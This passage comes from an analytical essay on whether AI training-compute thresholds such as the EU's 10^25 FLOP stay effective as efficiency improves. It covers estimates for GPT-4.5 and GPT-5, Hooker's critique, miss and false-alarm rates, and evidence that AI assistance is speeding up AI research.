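The period effects show how much scores changed for a given amount of compute. Models released between mid-2024 and March 2025 had an effect of 0.692 relative to those from late 2022 to mid-2023. Dividing by β gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so the earlier developers would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.5× a year, in line with the statistical estimates of r. But progress wasn't steady, since models from late 2023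 to mid-2024 already showed the whole gain.

This shared gain understates how far the requirement fell for the most efficient developers. In January 2023, the smallest model from a main developer to score 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with about 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. When smaller developers are included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training it further, so Minitron's figure leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities. Such models should not be excluded for that reason, because the uncounted compute is itself a concern under a threshold.

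At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. In their equation, compute adds 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracts 1.3.

That result depends on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. The study lists it as 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4 × 10^27, based on outside estimates it describes as very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 25% utilisation, that comes to between 8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, less than one-eleventh of the study's figure. That whole range is also above the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list of large models, so GPT-4.5 may have crossed the Californian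 threshold after all.

With these lower figures and the same β, compute would account for 1.5 to 2.1 of the 2.5, still more than any other factor. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the outside estimates, DeepSeek-V3 was the best remaining model. If only its active parameters are counted, DeepSeek-V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute explains just over a quarter of the improvement. The evidence that compute dominates at the frontier is therefore weaker than the headline percentages suggest.

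The study also leaves out reasoning models, for which the relationship between training compute and capability changed most. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI got a better model from a smaller training run because learning to reason brought a roughly tenfold gain. In the newsletter's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training instead spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning post-training.

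OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have taken more experiments, training data and time than OpenAI could manage while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. The speculative estimate for its whole training is 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

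GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI still found large benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though on different benchmarks. On the Rosetta Stone scale described earlier, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units, so tripling compute explains about 0.18 units, or 17%, of that gain. Better methods and data account for the rest.

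Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The most expensive models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, often weren't the best. Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a message quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. DeepSeek's flagship in 2025 and Kimi K2.5 in 2026 followed the same pattern below the EU threshold, as described earlier.

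Developers of the strongest closed models of 2026 disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether compute has started to matter more again. The final training run also uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

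### More capable, more dangerous?

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect risk to rise with capability. Many abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can be used for harm, and people rely more on capable models, so failures can do more damage. But a more capable model may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. They think the available data can't show which effect is larger for accidental harm.

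The risk of deliberate misuse depends heavily on who can use the model. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive security work. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 was safe, but the two companies released models with similar abilities in very different ways.

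A model's risk also depends on its safeguards. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) points out that a threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one has had safety training. She also notes that xTrimoPGLM, a biological model, exceeded the US threshold of 10^23 operations sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors.

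A model's risk can also change after training, because longer reasoning can replace some training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a threshold included inference compute, it would depend on how each user runs the model, which is much harder to regulate. Extra inference has limits, though, since a model of GPT-4's generation probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute.

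Capability still affects risk, because a model that can't help with an attack can't be misused for it. A model's capability sets a rough upper limit on some kinds of harm, while access, safeguards and society's defences determine how much of that harm is likely. A regulator who knows only the training compute can make a rough guess at that limit but has no information about access, safeguards or defences.

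### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

Hooker calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues mainly that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for any fixed threshold. Among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the best score on a public leaderboard rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

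Those examples show that newer models quickly overtake older ones, but they are weaker evidence about compute. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. Falcon was also seven months older. A regulator comparing models released at the same time would see a smaller effect.

Hooker's other major objection is that nobody can say which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but performance on particular tasks often doesn't follow a smooth curve, and researchers may have fewer than 100 models to fit one to. Programming is an exception, since it improves predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Lawmakers nonetheless chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations without explaining what danger they expected at those levels.

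Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they want to use only as a first filter before testing. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although user numbers are also a crude measure of harm.

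Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. With the same methods, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, but it could make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable. They considered "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods, but advised regulators against using it because researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

Hooker's essay predates the filter argument but contains an objection to it. As small models improve, some that need an audit will fall below the threshold and not get one. Later tests can remove models that the filter selected by mistake, but they can't find the ones it left out.

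She proposes instead that regulators examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. This threshold would adjust automatically, and she compares it to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income. If regulators ranked the 324 models that Epoch AI knew of above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, they would examine 16 to 32 of them. But someone would have to test all 324 to build the index, and compute thresholds exist largely to avoid that work.

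Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, also recommends self-adjusting thresholds and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere develops language models and employed Hooker at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the policy outcome. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and several of its points have held up.

Both sides relied on assumptions that can now be checked:

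| Assumption in 2024 | Made by | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training uses little compute, usually about 1% of pre-training and at most about 14% in large models | Heim and Koessler | no longer true of leading models |
| Post-training won't let models skip several generations of compute scaling | Heim and Koessler | weakened, since learning to reason was worth about one order of magnitude |
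| The link between compute and risk will change gradually | Heim and Koessler | doubtful, since reasoning changed it within about a year |
| Developers can estimate compute before training | Heim and Koessler | still true, but harder with reinforcement learning and synthetic data |
| No released model has reached 10^26 FLOP | Hooker | out of date since Grok 3 in February 2025 |
| The rules don't explain how to count operations | Hooker | largely out of date in the EU since July 2025 |
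| Small models are improving quickly | Hooker | still true |
| Nobody can predict at what scale a given danger appears | Hooker | probably still true of most dangers |

Another defence of thresholds, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the best. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth broke that pattern. But the EU's filter works as long as the leading models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the leading closed models of 2024 and 2025 still seem to have done so.

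Even that evidence is partly circular. To find models that might be above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as high as the weakest ones known to be above it. When developers disclosed too little, it sometimes estimated a model's compute from its scores. A list made this way will tend to show that capable models use a lot of compute.

### Misses and false alarms

A compute threshold is a classifier that sorts models into those that need attention and those that don't. It can make two kinds of mistake: misses, which are dangerous models below the threshold, and false alarms, which are harmless models above it. How often each occurs depends on what the regulator is trying to catch.

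Suppose that a typical developer first needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some hazardous ability, close to the estimate for GPT-5, and that the threshold is 10^25. The requirement then falls threefold a year. Suppose also that developers vary in efficiency as much as the individual models in the study by Mertens and colleagues, with a 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude. Among models that just reach the ability, the share below the threshold is

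share missed = Φ((log L − log R) / 0.63)

L is the threshold, R is the typical requirement, and Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. The last column applies the same formula to the newest frontier models, assuming that a typical developer needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP every year to match the current leaders.

| Years | Typical compute for the fixed hazard | Missed if all developers were equally efficient | Missed with the spread | Newest frontier models missed |
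|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 0% | 36% | 13% |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 100% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 100% | 88% | 13% |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 100% | 97% | 13% |

If all developers were equally efficient, the threshold would work perfectly for almost a year and a half and then fail completely. Because efficiency varies, coverage instead declines gradually, with the most efficient developers falling outside it from the start and some inefficient ones remaining covered for years. At r = 10, the threshold would miss 68% of such models after one year and 98% after two. If data errors accounted for half of the measured spread on the logarithmic scale, the initial miss rate would be about 1% instead of 13%, but the threshold would still miss most such models after two years.

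The filter for frontier models doesn't deteriorate, because matching each year's leaders still takes a large training run as long as the leaders keep spending. Its miss rate depends on the gap between the threshold and the compute used at the frontier, not on r. If the frontier requirement rose to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the miss rate would fall to 2%. With the requirement still at 5 × 10^25, a threshold of 10^26 would miss 68% of frontier models from the first year. The coverage of California's threshold therefore depends much more than that of the EU's on whether leading developers return to larger training runs.

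False alarms, by contrast, become less common over time. In the example, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has an 80% chance of lacking the fixed hazard at the start, but only a 7% chance after three years. By then, nearly every model above the threshold would have the hazard, but so would most models just below it.

A threshold meant to identify frontier models produces more false alarms as ordinary developers use more compute. If the forecast of 77 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2026 is right and only the 10 to 20 most advanced need attention, about three-quarters or more of the alarms will be false. Under Heim and Koessler's approach, this is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads only to notification and testing, and if developers can drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The approach has no similar remedy for a model that reaches a known hazardous capability two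 years after frontier models did, using 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because its developer doesn't have to test a model below the threshold.

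## Will compute requirements fall faster or slower in the coming years?

The miss rates in that example, like most forecasts of how long a threshold will last, are based on a constant r. But r could rise because AI systems now do part of the work of finding better methods, or fall if researchers run short of chips for experiments, good data or easy improvements. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress has sped up for at least one leading developer, so r seems more likely to rise than fall over the next year or two. It is much less clear how much of the speed-up will reach developers below the thresholds.

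### How more research raises r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* relates r to the growth of research effort, which combines human researchers, the chips they use for experiments and the AI systems that help them. If effort grows by a factor of s each year, then in the long run

r = s^ρ

where ρ is the return to research. The paper takes both r and s to be about 3, which makes ρ about 1. If effort grew tenfold each year, r would rise to 10. If effort stopped growing, r would sink towards 1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

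A one-time boost to research raises r only temporarily. In the simplest model, with ρ at 1, efficiency is proportional to all the research done so far. If research effort triples every year and AI then doubles it overnight, the compute needed for a capability falls fivefold over the next year instead of threefold, then 3.4-fold and 3.1-fold in the two years after that. In total, the boost halves the compute requirement relative to what it would have been, so the requirement falls below any given threshold about eight months earlier.

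For r to stay high, AI's contribution has to keep growing. It might, because better methods produce more capable AI systems, which can then do more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this loop would sustain itself, without more staff or chips, if each point gained on Epoch AI's capability index made research 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, over a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and the paper considers even this figure too high.

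Efficiency progress enters a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share is 0% among the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Whether progress accelerates this way therefore depends largely on its current rate, which researchers don't know well.

### Measurements from inside the companies

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measures how much AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, speed up the company's research. In October, the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But they failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

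These figures show how much work agents can do, but they don't give a value for r. A forum post, *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), uses OpenAI's charts to argue that agents have had a modest effect on progress. Researchers' use of coding agents had grown by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had hardly risen. A shortage of chips could explain this. Researchers may also be running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a count would miss.

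The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), their main finding is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

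METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This central estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

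Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of overall progress requires methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so better methods would have to supply all of the acceleration.

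That multiplier applies to the logarithm of r, so its effect on r itself is large. If progress speeds up by a factor of a while training compute keeps growing by a factor of g each year, then

ln r(new) = a × (ln r + ln g) − ln g

The table assumes that r was 3 and that training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Speed-up of overall progress | New r | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2.1 years |
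| 1.1× (lowest of METR's analyses) | 3.8 | 1.7 years |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 8 | 1.1 years |
| 1.9× (Anthropic, central estimate) | 28 | 0.7 years |
| 2.9× (highest of METR's analyses) | 340 | 0.4 years |

The 1.4× estimate is probably the best guide to coverage, because it includes other developers who might match a capability with less compute. The Anthropic figures cover frontier progress at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers. They also include improvements that help only the largest runs, which wouldn't reduce the compute needed for capabilities that already exist.

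Some of the help from AI won't affect r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster. That would make a dollar threshold lose coverage sooner, but not a FLOP threshold, because faster code usually performs the same number of operations.

### Do researchers need large experiments?

AI can multiply the labour available for research much faster than anyone can build chips. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. In that model, ten times the labour with the same chips produces only 3.2 times as much research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and training compute on experiments and other work outside the final training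 runs. But the one study the paper cites on how well labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

In another METR study, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers continued to produce improvements. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't check it.

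In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each, he estimated the total compute of the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, one 250,000th of the EU threshold. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, although some of these needed many chips. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

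Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half would still have been possible if each experiment had used no more compute than GPT-2's training, or if researchers had only had eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow efficiency progress dramatically.

However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required grew 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and require hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That would exclude most small laboratories, but 10^24 FLOP is still only a tenth of the EU threshold.

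Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so discovering the innovations took more compute than estimated. They also leave out post-training and the secret methods of closed developers. But researchers under a cap would have had reason to use compute more carefully. A more serious limitation for predicting r is that the catalogue counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 1% of training compute or 90%.

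### When better methods need bigger runs

A method can be cheap to discover and still need a large training run to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with two equations, in which C stands for capability, A for the quality of methods and T for training compute:

- Usual model: C = A × T
- Scale-biased model: C = min(A, T) × T

In the second equation, better methods help only until A equals T. Beyond that point, a developer needs more compute to benefit from them. The paper presents this as an extreme case, but the case shows how strong scale dependence would affect a threshold. The table gives the compute needed for a fixed capability of 10,000, in arbitrary units.

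| Quality of methods, A | Compute needed, usual model | Compute needed, scale-biased model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

The two models predict the same decline at first, but in the scale-biased model the requirement stops falling at 100, however good the methods become. A threshold below 100 would then cover the capability permanently. A regulator who measured r during the early decline would not be able to tell from it that the requirement would stop falling.

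That result is reassuring, but it isn't safe to rely on. Developers may have found so many methods that favour large runs because they kept building larger runs. If compute became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do. The paper calls this "directed technical change".

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a shortage of compute would slow progress. Most of their apparent disagreement with Barnett comes from not distinguishing between discovering a method and benefiting from it. Barnett's limits would have allowed researchers to invent the Transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older design grew with the size of the training run. Under a strict cap, researchers could have had the method without most of the gain, and they might not have noticed its value.

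Barnett's count and the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues still point to different forecasts if chip supplies stop growing. The count suggests many innovations would continue to arrive. In the analysis, however, two scale-dependent changes account for most of the past gain, so the number of innovations is a poor guide to how much progress would remain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that efficiency progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. An r of 3 would then fall to 1.7 and an r of 10 to 3.2, doubling the tenfold time in both cases.

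Training compute is still growing, but limits on power or capital, or local opposition, could slow that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Data and secrecy

Better data has produced much of the past efficiency gains, and some ways of improving data will run out. Developers can remove the worst web pages from their training data only once. They can also pay experts to demonstrate their skills, but Forethought argues that improving data becomes harder once a model is better than the best human experts. AI systems would then have to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes a lot of compute.

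New methods bring a similar problem. Today's models understand Transformers partly because people have written so much about them, and no such writing will exist about a method that an AI system has just invented. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it. In its example, each step takes 50% longer, which would lower an r of 3 to 2.1 and an r of 10 to 4.6. But these problems arise mainly once AI is as good at research as people are, and by then AI may have raised r considerably.

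Followers could catch up more slowly, even while leading developers speed up, if those developers keep their methods secret or prevent others from distilling their strongest models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

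Secrecy probably delays the loss of coverage by months rather than years, given how quickly open models have caught up so far. It may also become less effective as AI improves. *The Closing Window* warns that restricting human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. The same applies to secrecy, because a lagging developer could use capable research agents to rediscover a leader's unpublished methods.

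### When ordinary hardware is enough

*The Closing Window* considers a much stricter regime than today's laws, in which governments would ban training runs above a threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. As methods improved, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. The paper argues that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough for such a run.

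The paper doesn't choose among estimates that compute requirements fall by 3× to 60× a year, but it says that governments would need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. That fits the top of the range better than the bottom. Requirements fall tenfold in less than seven months at 60× a year, but take about two years to do so at 3×.

The date of the endpoint varies even more. Suppose a dangerous capability initially takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as in the earlier worked example. At 25% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so eight of them perform 6.3 × 10^22. A consumer card a fifth as fast as an H100 would perform 1.6 × 10^21. The table shows how many years it takes before a training run that produces the capability fits within each limit. The last column assumes that consumer cards become 1.4 times faster each year.

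| r | EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | Eight H100s for a year | One of today's consumer cards for a year | One consumer card, with faster cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 13 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 12 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

If r stays above 1, the endpoint eventually arrives, so the paper's argument is sound, but reaching that endpoint could take three years or eighteen. The EU threshold would stop covering the capability in less than a third of the time it would take for the compute requirement to fall to what one of today's consumer cards can supply.

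The calculation also assumes that r stays constant while the compute requirement falls by five and a half orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives one long record of such a decline, in which better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. That is nearly three orders of magnitude. At the same rate, the requirement would take more than 13 years to fall to what the consumer card can supply. The decline could also stop early if the capability depends on methods that work only in large runs, or if the model doesn't fit in the card's memory.

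Monitoring could fail well before a single card is enough for the training run. Eight H100s fit in one server, and after 3.9 years of progress at r = 10, that server could complete the run in a year. Developers might also evade a limit on cluster size by linking many small clusters, a technique called distributed training. Monitoring could then fail while the run still requires far more compute than any one cluster can provide.
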